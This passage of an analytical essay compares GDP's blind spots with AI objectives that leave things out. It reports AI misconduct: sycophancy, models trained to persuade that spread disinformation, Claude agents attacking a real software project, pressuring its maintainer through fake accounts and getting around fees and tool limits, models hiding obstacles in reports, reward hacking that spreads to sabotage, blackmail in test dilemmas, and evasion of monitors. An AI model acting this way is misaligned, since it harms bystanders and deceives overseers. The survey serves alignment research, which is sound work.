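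Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied a reward that measures the right thing badly. They let one large model play the part of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate its ratings, and then optimized a language model against the imitations. When they did this by picking the best of many sampled answers, true quality followed a simple curve:

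quality gained = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. True value rises and falls in the same way in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content feed, but in this case the reward isn't missing any feature.

Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had the true scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers of general-purpose systems can't find it in advance, and so should limit how hard they optimize. The paper presents no data of its own, but developers do usually lack a true score to check against.

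### What people click on and what they want

Twitter's ranking algorithm chose posts by predicted engagement, meaning likes, replies and similar reactions. The preregistered study *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared its choices with a reverse-chronological feed. The algorithm amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

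Ranking by engagement has both faults, because engagement is a poor measure of what users want to read and the objective omits their feelings about political opponents. Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by what users said they preferred, which corrects the first fault. Angry and hostile posts became less common, but the new ranking may have favoured posts that users already agreed with. If so, a better measure of each user's wishes would reduce contact with opposing views, which neither ranking takes into account.

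The audit compares two ways of ordering posts at one point in time. It is good evidence that ranking by engagement does some harm, but it can't show whether the harm keeps growing as the ranking gets better at increasing engagement.

OpenAI ran into a related problem when it gave users' approval a larger role in training. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what happened.

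OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and the update's other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The objective still included candour but gave it too little weight, which is the fault in Cross and colleagues' restaurant example.

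OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but its checks before release did not include a test for it. The update did well on standard evaluations. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial had liked it. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first note on the episode, which a user quoted on its developer forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

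This is an early assessment by the company responsible. It gives no figures and doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes. It does document well how approval from users hid the problem, since the model was flattering the people who tried it.

### Training models to sell, campaign and post

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a controlled version of this experiment on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

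El and Zou had a model write two messages from the same source. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty readers, each with a different persona, who chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the readers had thought of both messages. After training, GPT-4o compared the test messages with their sources and flagged false claims and other harms.

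The readers saw only the messages, so they could not reward accuracy. The training objective therefore omitted truth, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

| Job and model | Gain, in percentage points | Harm | Before training | After training |
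|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

(The abstract pairs some gains with costs from a different model or training method, so not all of its pairs match these.) Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also rose in both models. Across both training methods, harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons.

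Some of the false claims were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the toll in the article was at least 78.

El and Zou mostly report relative changes, which make the harm sound larger than it was. The 188.6% rise in disinformation they report for Qwen was from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. If GPT-4o checked one message per test source, that is about 17 posts before training and 49 after, which is hard to attribute to chance. On the same assumption, sales pitches with false claims rose from about 9 to 13 for Qwen and from about 23 to 27 for Llama, which could be chance. El and Zou got stable results when they ran the check three times, but that doesn't measure how much the counts would change with a different set of products.

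Llama's social media posts are the one clear exception. Engagement rose and disinformation fell under both training methods. Before training, Llama wrote far more false posts than Qwen, and perhaps the simulated readers disliked some of them.

People also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in sales wasn't only a quirk of the simulated readers. The experiment supports the prediction of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model that accuracy would fall, but not that it would fall to an extreme. After one pass through the training data, about 95% of Qwen's posts still contained no disinformation that GPT-4o could find. It's unclear whether heavier training would have made accuracy much lower.

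### Agents that finish the task

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its instructions serve as its objective, and they leave out nearly everything about the people it might affect.

The plainest case of omission comes from a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). As a hacking exercise, the institute asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment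 failures in AISI's incident* (2026), describes malicious code that the model submitted to a real software project and fake accounts it created to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute hadn't told its models to avoid the internet. The maintainer's interests were therefore missing from the objective, and the model overrode them to achieve it. But the institute's researchers weren't sure when the model understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. If it believed the maintainer was fictional, it wasn't knowingly trading away a real person's welfare.

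That doubt is stronger in four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected the models to the real internet. The objective was wrong about the models' environment, which is a different fault from leaving something out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. The company reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged and found nothing else as severe. Four in 481 million is not a failure rate, though, because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything.

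Smaller side effects seem to be more varied. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, sorts them into four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
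- It used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects, and it considers them much less severe than the earlier break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

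The form fits the idea of an omitted feature, since the task leaves out whoever has to deal with a false submission. The last two kinds fit less well. A fee or a limit on a tool signals that somebody objects, and the model treated it as another obstacle. If the model was already working around a sign of the owner's wishes, adding those wishes to the instructions might not have helped.

### Leaving problems out of the report

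An agent can also leave things out when it reports on its work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, Sol, in November 2026, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception". Both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

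In its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle and says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. That suggests part of the problem was a gap in the instructions, which the designers could fill once they noticed it. How the work is measured could also contribute. If people or automated graders judge the work by its final report, a report that mentions no problems will tend to score better, even if the file was missing.

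Mismeasurement is the fault in reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests when the program doesn't work. To see what else changes when a model learns to do this, Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding tasks of the kind used to develop Claude, and reported the results in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to.

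The theory of omitted features doesn't predict that the model would sabotage a safety tool, because doing so frees no resources that could raise its score on a coding test. The damage spread through what the model had learned about how to behave, so a model may harm things that never competed with its objective.

### Norms that nobody wrote down

The same spread can benefit people when a model has learned the customs that cover what its instructions leave out. Mythos 5 stayed within the exercise in 34 of its 43 runs, although it had no instruction to stay off the internet.

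Monitoring of ordinary use suggests the same conclusion. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitors found the model getting around a restriction in less than 0.01% of its outputs and making unauthorized transfers of data in less than 0.0002%. These figures include only what the monitors detected, and a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 cases in every million outputs. Even so, they are much lower than we would expect from a system that sacrifices whatever its instructions leave out.

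In a separate review, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic examined evaluations of unreleased models run in its sandbox, a closed testing environment. It found no case of a model breaking the sandbox to reach outside resources it wasn't supposed to. Models did use gaps that people had mistakenly left in the setup, but they didn't compromise any system outside it.

A model can know a norm and still break it, even when its instructions mention the good at stake. When the UK institute replayed its scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, though the same model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. El and Zou's models became less truthful despite instructions to be truthful.

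Anthropic has had some success in closing this gap. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on a failure they had found in the Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, an agent with a strong goal could reach it by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it took the bait. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

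| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with good reasons for declining | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The first kind of training had little effect, even though its situations were nearly the same as those in the test. The last kind used only conversations in which a person could get what they wanted by breaking a rule and Claude helped them think it through, with no agents involved. It matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data. It also did best on a separate, broader set of audits, where direct training on the dilemmas had not helped.

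The quality of the reasoning in the examples mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model used no tools. When given tools, the model seems to have fallen back on patterns from text it was trained on earlier, including stories about AIs that go wrong. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Training it on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

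If that explanation is right, what happens to an omitted feature depends on a model's default behavior in situations its training hasn't covered. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimizer has no such defaults. A model's defaults also depend on developers' choices. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about the rules the models were meant to follow, then gave them all identical training in how to behave. The models could end up with different values depending on what the documents had described.

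The evidence from *Teaching Claude Why* is limited because the experiments used older models and Anthropic designed both the training and the tests. The dilemmas also give the model chances to commit obvious wrongdoing, such as blackmail. A model that avoids this could still make a less dramatic mistake, such as deleting a colleague's folder while freeing up space on a shared drive.

### Do more capable models do better?

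Some newer models do much better than the ones they replaced. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks, without its product safeguards, and checked whether they went beyond the targets they were allowed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to the later model's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. In one of Anthropic's tests, the testers steered the model by writing the opening of its output. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then took destructive actions in 40% to 48% of coding sessions, and Mythos Preview in 18% to 25%. When the UK institute replayed its scenario, it also found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5.

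Other results go the opposite way. Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct that Kutasov and colleagues studied than Sonnet 4, a smaller model of the same generation. GPT-6.2 Astra left out more obstacles than its predecessor. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6, when prompted to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective", was more willing to manipulate or deceive others than earlier models from Anthropic and other developers (Axios, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, 2026). Of these tests, this one comes closest to the theorists' optimizer, because the model was told to ignore everything the objective omits. Anthropic noted in a risk report that even Mythos Preview showed a "willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks".

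These comparisons don't isolate the effect of capability. A newer model is usually both more capable and differently trained, so improvements or setbacks may come from strengths or gaps in its safety training. Comparing Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 isolates capability a little better because the two were released together, but they are only one pair.

Tests are also becoming less informative as models get better at recognizing them. GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment, according to the news site Transformer. Apollo was describing its own tests, but its warning is also a reason for caution about the fall from 48% to zero in OpenAI's results. GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of knowing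 when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Mowshowitz concludes from the GPT-6.2 results that a new model that only matches the old one's scores is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges facing models to grow. That seems right if developers give the newer model longer tasks and more access, since the same rate of side effects would then do more damage. But this doesn't show that the models themselves are getting worse. To find out, researchers would have to give the same safety training to models of several sizes and test them on tasks that the models couldn't tell apart from real work.

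## How far does an economy resemble an AI optimizer?

Tests of current models can't yet show how future, more capable systems will treat the things their objectives omit. The economy has a much longer record, but that record is useful for forecasting only if economies and AI systems are alike in the ways that matter. The table lists the main differences. "Too gloomy" means AI would probably do less damage to omitted goods than the economic record suggests, and "too mild" means it would probably do more.

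| In an economy | In an AI system | As a forecast for AI, the economic record is |
|---|---|---|
| Many people pursue conflicting aims | Training pushes towards one overall score | Mostly too mild |
| GDP is a report that governments partly steer by | The reward shapes the system directly | Too mild |
| Scarcity raises prices, and voters object | The objective doesn't respond when an omitted good runs short | Too mild |
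| Losses build up over decades | Losses could build up much faster | Too mild, unless correction speeds up too |
| Some losses are permanent | Some losses are permanent | About right |
| GDP can't take account of unstated wishes | A model can often work them out | Too gloomy |
| Societies change their goals slowly | Developers can rewrite an objective in days | Too gloomy, while people stay in control |

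### Many aims and one score

An economy has no objective of its own. People in it want different things, and combining their preferences doesn't always produce a consistent goal, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785. Suppose three voters are deciding whether to use a valley for a forest, farmland or a dam. The first prefers the forest, then farmland, then the dam; the second prefers farmland, then the dam, then the forest; and the third prefers the dam, then the forest, then farmland. Two of the three prefer the forest to farmland, two prefer farmland to the dam, and two prefer the dam to the forest, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the only voting rule that meets a few reasonable conditions and always avoids this kind of problem is to let one person decide everything.

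Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes into account everyone else it affects. Condorcet's and Arrow's results mean that society generally has no complete ranking of outcomes for AI to follow. For social alignment, Korinek and Balwit would therefore hold AI to a partial ranking, made up of the choices on which nearly everyone agrees, such as saving lives.

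People in an economy have conflicting aims, which gives some protection to goods that nobody measures. When a tannery fouls a river, the fishers downstream can complain, sue or vote. An optimizer with a single score has no such opponents inside it, so the economic record understates how far it would deplete unmeasured goods.

But having many agents also causes losses. On the open lake in the earlier example, 40 crews overfished because each ignored the harm to the rest. A single AI system running the whole fleet for profit would stop at 20 boats, even if its objective didn't mention fish stocks. The record of overfishing therefore overstates how much a single system would deplete goods that support the counted ones. The advantage of a single system disappears if 40 owners each send out their own AI agent.

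Companies also need employees to carry out their plans, and some employees refuse. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an essay that treats AI alignment as a special case of a misalignment built into capitalism, raises the concern that AI will remove this check by replacing employees. The essay's main example suggests that the check was never very strong. Purdue Pharma marketed the painkiller OxyContin by playing down how addictive it was. It needed doctors to prescribe the drug and pharmacies to keep filling the prescriptions, and many of them did.

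### A report and a reward

Statisticians publish GDP after the fact, and most people have no stake in the figure. A reward influences an AI system much more strongly, because training changes the system in whatever way raises the score. The monitoring studies found that officials responded to readings when their careers depended on them. An AI system in training is more like those officials than like a trawler's owner, so the wider economic record understates how strongly a reward can shape the system's behavior.

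An economy may shape AI as well as resemble it. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI inherits the faults of the economy that produces it. AI companies compete for profit and market share in an economy that aims for growth, so their systems are unlikely to serve human well-being or the environment. The paper recommends changing who owns the companies and having AI aim for enough of several goods instead of as much as possible of one.

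The part about companies is plausible. OpenAI's sycophantic update, for example, gave more weight to users' approval, which a company competing for users has good reason to want. But O'Neill and colleagues also claim that in a growth-seeking economy "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal", which doesn't follow. Developers train models to finish tasks and satisfy users, not to raise GDP, and a cooperative competing for the same users could make the same mistake as OpenAI. Testing the claim would require comparing AI systems built under different economic arrangements, which the paper doesn't do.

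Their warning about growth doesn't depend on comparing an economy to an AI optimizer. If AI makes the economy grow much faster, that growth could use up nature just as ordinary growth can. They expect greater efficiency to help little, because people tend to produce and consume more when factories become more efficient. The economic record is direct evidence on this question, and it is mixed. Wild fish stocks shrank as output grew, but American air got cleaner under legal limits.

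### Prices, voters and delay

When a good with an owner runs short, its price rises. Buyers look for substitutes, and the owner has a reason to save some for later. The Soviet economy shows what can happen without that price signal. According to a 1989 travel report retold in *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, Soviet drivers' cars had no windshield wipers because thieves often took the blades and replacements were hard to find. Factories could make wipers, but planners had no good way to find out how many blades people needed. This is only an anecdote, but an economy run to a written plan resembles the theorists' optimizer more than a market economy does, and it was worse at detecting what the plan had missed.

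A higher price protects a good only if somebody controls access to it. If the price of fish from the open lake doubles, overfishing gets worse. With n boats, each boat's catch now sells for $200,000 − $4,000 × n and still costs $20,000 to land, so the number of boats rises from 40 to 45. Each crew then catches half as many fish as before, and the total catch falls by 44%.

For goods that nobody owns, correction has to come from politics, and it tends to be slow. How much remains by then depends on both the speed of the loss and the delay. If people use up a fraction r of the remaining stock each year, and it takes T years for someone to stop them, then

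share left = e^(−r × T)

| Yearly rate of loss | Years until correction | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 67% |
| 20% | 20 | 2% |
| 20% | 2 | 67% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 90% |

AI would be worse than the economy on this count only if it sped up the loss more than the correction.

There is some reason to expect faster change to be worse. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance. When it took a great deal of labour, governments reserved it for high-value targets, and a law against mass surveillance would have been unnecessary. AI reduced the labour required, and the old rules no longer sufficed. But Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, points out that speed can help. Climate change might have provoked a stronger response if its effects had appeared sooner. If change is too fast, though, the first warning may come too late to act on. Clarke is very unsure how these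 effects balance, but leans towards thinking faster change is worse, because institutions move slowly even when people are alarmed.

The formula also assumes that a stock can recover once the loss stops. An extinct species can't recover, and a secret that an AI agent has posted online can't be made secret again, though a deleted folder may have a backup. Societies can also find a change hard to reverse without any physical loss. In Clarke's example, farming arguably made people less healthy for thousands of years, but farming communities couldn't easily go back to hunting and gathering because their populations had grown too large and they had probably lost some of the skills. A society that let AI do most of its work could have similar trouble doing without it.

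### A vase in the robot's path

Most contracts work even though they leave out nearly everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example from earlier AI research. A robot gets a reward for every box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the vase doesn't affect its reward. A human mover on the same terms would walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to the mover's contract. A mover who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or face criticism, and would probably feel guilty.

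A general rule against disturbing things wouldn't work as well. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody will care about the vase, unless it's sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore wanted AI to learn to work out what a community's norms require in a given situation, rather than store a fixed list of norms.

Language models have since learned much of this from human writing. In 2022, Korinek and Balwit expected AI to have trouble with common sense. In their example, a man getting ready for a party at 11 p.m. tells his phone to "call Jon", and it wakes his boss instead of calling his brother Jonathan. A current model with access to his contacts would have a good chance of getting this right, or would ask which Jon he meant. GDP can't infer what someone wants from context. This difference is probably the strongest reason to think that the economic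 record is too pessimistic a guide to AI.

But understanding a norm is not enough to make a model follow it, as Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project showed. The mover has something to lose by breaking a norm, while a model obeys only if its training has made it inclined to.

Designing an AI system to work out what its user wants also does little to protect anyone else. Korinek and Balwit imagine a developer, Mark, whose recommendation system raises engagement on a social network but also makes people on the network more polarized. If Mark is dismayed, he gave the system too narrow a goal, and a system with a more accurate model of his wishes would have avoided the harm. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants while harming other people.

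Most of the environmental losses in the economic record are of the second kind. A tannery's owner may know that waste kills fish. A model that understood the owner's wishes would go on polluting unless it also gave weight to the fishers' interests. So inferring wishes helps least with the type of loss that the economic record mainly covers. For such cases, Korinek and Balwit suggest the remedies governments already use on polluters, such as bans and taxes, along with rules that apply directly to AI systems.

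### Rewriting the objective

OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic model within four days of releasing it. National accountants revise their rules about every fifteen years, and governments can take even longer to change their goals. As long as developers can replace an objective this quickly, the economic record is too pessimistic a guide to AI.

A flawed objective is easiest to correct when a system only gives advice. In the 1950s, the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to work out his ideal diet, and it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. His objective had obviously left something out, but he could reject the advice. He would have had less time to notice the problem if an agent had been ordering the food itself.

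Objectives could become harder to rewrite as AI systems become more capable. An employer who wants to change a contract usually has to offer the worker something in return. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a powerful AI might similarly need an incentive to accept a new reward. If it expected people to rewrite its reward, it might withhold information to preserve the old one.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a more gradual loss of control in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. He said that if people build a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they will eventually be unable to undo the changes, because almost everyone active in the world will oppose undoing them. By then, most of those actors would be AI systems. In that case, economic history would understate the risk, since the people in an economy have always been able to change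 its rules, however slowly.

### Will measurable goals crowd out the rest?

Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" is the best-known argument that AI will do to society roughly what critics say GDP does. Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to find out whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to reach, so organizations that pursue them gain a growing share of resources. People fix the worst proxies for a while, until the system becomes too complicated to correct. Meanwhile, wealth and reported safety look good because the systems are optimizing them.

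Clarke gives five reasons why people might not correct the problem in time: competition, lobbying by those who benefit, honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong, dependence on the systems, and resistance from the systems themselves. That disagreement would be hard to settle because most available numbers would be going up.

One of Clarke's precedents is CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and judge their officers. In New York, reported crime was down 80% one year, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. These figures are rough because Clarke's source is a podcast. The misreporting eventually came to light, but Clarke thinks interference by AI could be harder to catch because people can't easily tell why a model did something. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that humans are even harder to interpret than models.

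Richard Ngo, who also works on AI, thinks the pressure towards measurable goals is much weaker than Christiano claims. Politicians pass up many of the policies that economists say would raise GDP. The largest technology companies have enough cash that they don't have to chase every short-term gain, and governments regulate finance and health care heavily. Ngo also argues that an AI able to run large parts of the economy should be able to pursue a vaguely stated goal. Christiano answered that his argument doesn't require competition to get stronger, only that AI help more with measurable goals than with other goals.

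The evidence on GDP favours Ngo. Most people who deplete nature aren't trying to raise GDP, and language models already follow vague instructions fairly well. But Chinese officials did respond strongly to measures that affected their promotion, and AI training applies that kind of pressure at every step. It is harder to know what a model learns from this pressure. A model trained on people's ratings might learn to do what they mean, or to do whatever they would rate highly. These look the same until the model finds a way to get a high rating for bad work, and we can't tell from economic history which one a model has learned.

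### What a forecast needs

Bob tells Alice that her rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test his argument, however accurate it is otherwise. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, use this story to introduce a method: take an argument apart and ask what a model must contain to test each step. They apply it to the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on the claim, but conclude that a model capable of testing it would need to meet these conditions:

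- Somebody has at least tried to make it an accurate model of the thing in question. Chess can't serve as a model of war between medieval kingdoms.
- The things people care about aren't basic parts of the model. An AI that chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" teaches us nothing.
- The AI can change or dismantle almost anything.
- Human extinction is a possible outcome.
- The AI has some way around restrictions, such as acting through other people, copying itself, tampering with the restriction or using something its designers didn't know about.

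Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a content feed doesn't meet most of these conditions. Community well-being is one of its four numbers, and nobody in the model can object or intervene. The model explains why an omitted feature would fall, but not whether people could stop a powerful AI.

Kovarik and colleagues say that the real world meets all of their conditions but is too complicated for anyone to prove which strategies are best in it. The economy is part of the real world, so its history includes reactions and surprises that a formal model leaves out. But it doesn't include any single agent that could outmanoeuvre everyone else, so the economy seems a poor model of AI for forecasting extinction.

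Forecasting depletion requires much less. The record has to include a measure that someone works hard to raise, omitted goods that compete with it, and people who can notice the loss and respond. The Chinese pollution studies include all three, and the global wealth figures include some of them.

### Which predictions the record supports

The economic record supports the prediction that when training or instructions push an AI hard to improve a measure, omitted goods that compete with it will tend to decline unless something else protects them. The measure may look healthy while that happens. The record also gives good reason to expect that people will sometimes notice the decline late, and that noticing won't be enough unless someone has both the power and a reason to act.

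Some omitted goods improved even in an economy with no ability to infer anyone's wishes, so the comparison with an economy doesn't support the prediction that every omitted good will fall as far as it can. We also can't use it to predict how fast AI would deplete an omitted good, because that depends on how quickly damage occurs relative to correction, which hasn't yet been observed at AI's speed. Societies have survived eighty years of incomplete accounts, but this is weak evidence that they could survive a powerful AI with an incomplete objective, because people could still change course throughout those years.

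## What have satellite accounts changed?

Statisticians use satellite accounts to record what the core national accounts omit, without changing GDP. These are sets of tables that follow the same definitions as the core accounts. The UN's System of Environmental-Economic Accounting (SEEA) sets the international rules for satellite accounts of nature. The first SEEA handbook came out in 1993, so governments have had more than thirty years to act on such accounts.

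### One forest in four tables

SEEA has two parts, and the OECD's *Measuring natural resources* uses a forest to explain the difference. The Central Framework (2012) measures the forest's resources separately, such as land, soil, timber and possibly water and wild animals. Ecosystem Accounting (2021) treats the forest as a single asset that provides services, from timber to clean water.

Ecosystem Accounting uses four kinds of table, for extent, condition, services and assets. Suppose farmers clear 500 hectares of a 10,000-hectare forest. With made-up figures, the accounts might look like this:

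| Table | Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | Area of forest | 10,000 hectares | 9,500 hectares |
| Condition | Quality of the forest, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Services | Timber per year | 20,000 m³, worth $1.0 million | 19,000 m³, worth $0.95 million |
| Services | Water filtered per year | 30 million m³, worth $1.5 million | 27 million m³, worth $1.35 million |
| Services | Visits per year | 50,000, worth $0.5 million | 50,000, worth $0.5 million |
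| Assets | Present value of future services | $75 million | $70 million |

The asset value here is 25 times the yearly value of the services, which assumes that they continue forever and that a dollar next year is worth 4% less than a dollar today. The forest loses $5 million in value. Timber accounts for $1.25 million of the loss and water for the other $3.75 million, so accountants who valued only the timber would miss three-quarters of it. (The table leaves out the one-off sale of the felled trees.)

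The extent table would also show 500 hectares of new farmland, so a reader could see that farms had replaced forest. Readers couldn't confirm that change for low-income countries from the World Bank's wealth data.

Statisticians can measure an ecosystem's area and condition without prices, but they have to estimate what the water it filters is worth. The valuation chapters of Ecosystem Accounting are still experimental and not part of the agreed standard. The Central Framework has stricter limits on valuation. Its physical tables can include oil that nobody could extract at a profit, but statisticians give a money value only to assets that qualify for the national accounts.

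According to the OECD, the 1993 handbook on environmental accounting concentrated on putting money values on natural resources and calculating a "green GDP", which is GDP minus environmental losses. Later editions put more weight on physical quantities, such as tonnes of emissions and cubic metres of timber.

### Two governments that stopped counting

The United States published its first official environmental accounts in 1994. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had started intensive work on them in 1992, according to the National Academies, and President Clinton made green GDP a priority on Earth Day 1993. The bureau planned a multiyear project, but the first results covered only a few minerals.

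There were no further results. The Bureau of Economic Analysis recounts that Congress told the Commerce Department to suspend the work and get an outside review. The reasons have "never been made entirely clear", according to Resources' *Greening the GDP*. A National Research Council panel led by the economist William Nordhaus carried out the review and, Grist reported, urged the government to start again. The Bureau's later history, *Statistical Strides in a Fast-Paced World*, lists the accounts as discontinued.

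The bureau had intended these accounts to supplement the national accounts, so they couldn't have lowered GDP, but Congress stopped them anyway. Perhaps some members expected people to use the figures, but without a clear record of their reasons, this is a guess.

The next attempt began when President Biden signed an executive order on Earth Day 2022. The White House's *A New National Strategy to Reflect Natural Assets on America's Balance Sheet* (2022) credits that order with leading to the first natural capital accounts for the whole government. The final strategy followed in January 2023. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Releases National Strategy* (2023), the administration promised a multi-year effort to put nature on the national balance sheet "for the first time".

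President Trump revoked the 2022 order in January 2025. *Trump team junks a major nature study* (Doyle, 2025) reports that his administration also halted the National Nature Assessment, a study of the health of American nature, a few weeks before an early version was due. Colorado Public Radio's *Trump dismantled a first-of-its-kind nature report* (2025) traces that study to the same order. The study was separate from the accounts, so its end is weak evidence about them. Agencies can keep compiling statistics without an executive order, and it's unclear how much of the 2023 strategy they still follow.

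China went further than a satellite account and tried to publish an adjusted GDP. Its environment agency and statistics bureau began the work in 2004. In 2006, they estimated that pollution had cost about 512 billion yuan in 2004, or 3% of GDP, counting only the damage they could price. Several provinces objected, the two agencies disagreed about what to publish, and in 2007 the government shelved the next set of results.

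The provinces had an obvious motive to oppose green GDP. Superiors compared local officials on economic growth, and a green GDP for each province could have changed who looked successful. Members of the US Congress weren't ranked this way, yet both programs ended after a single official release.

### Accounts that few people use

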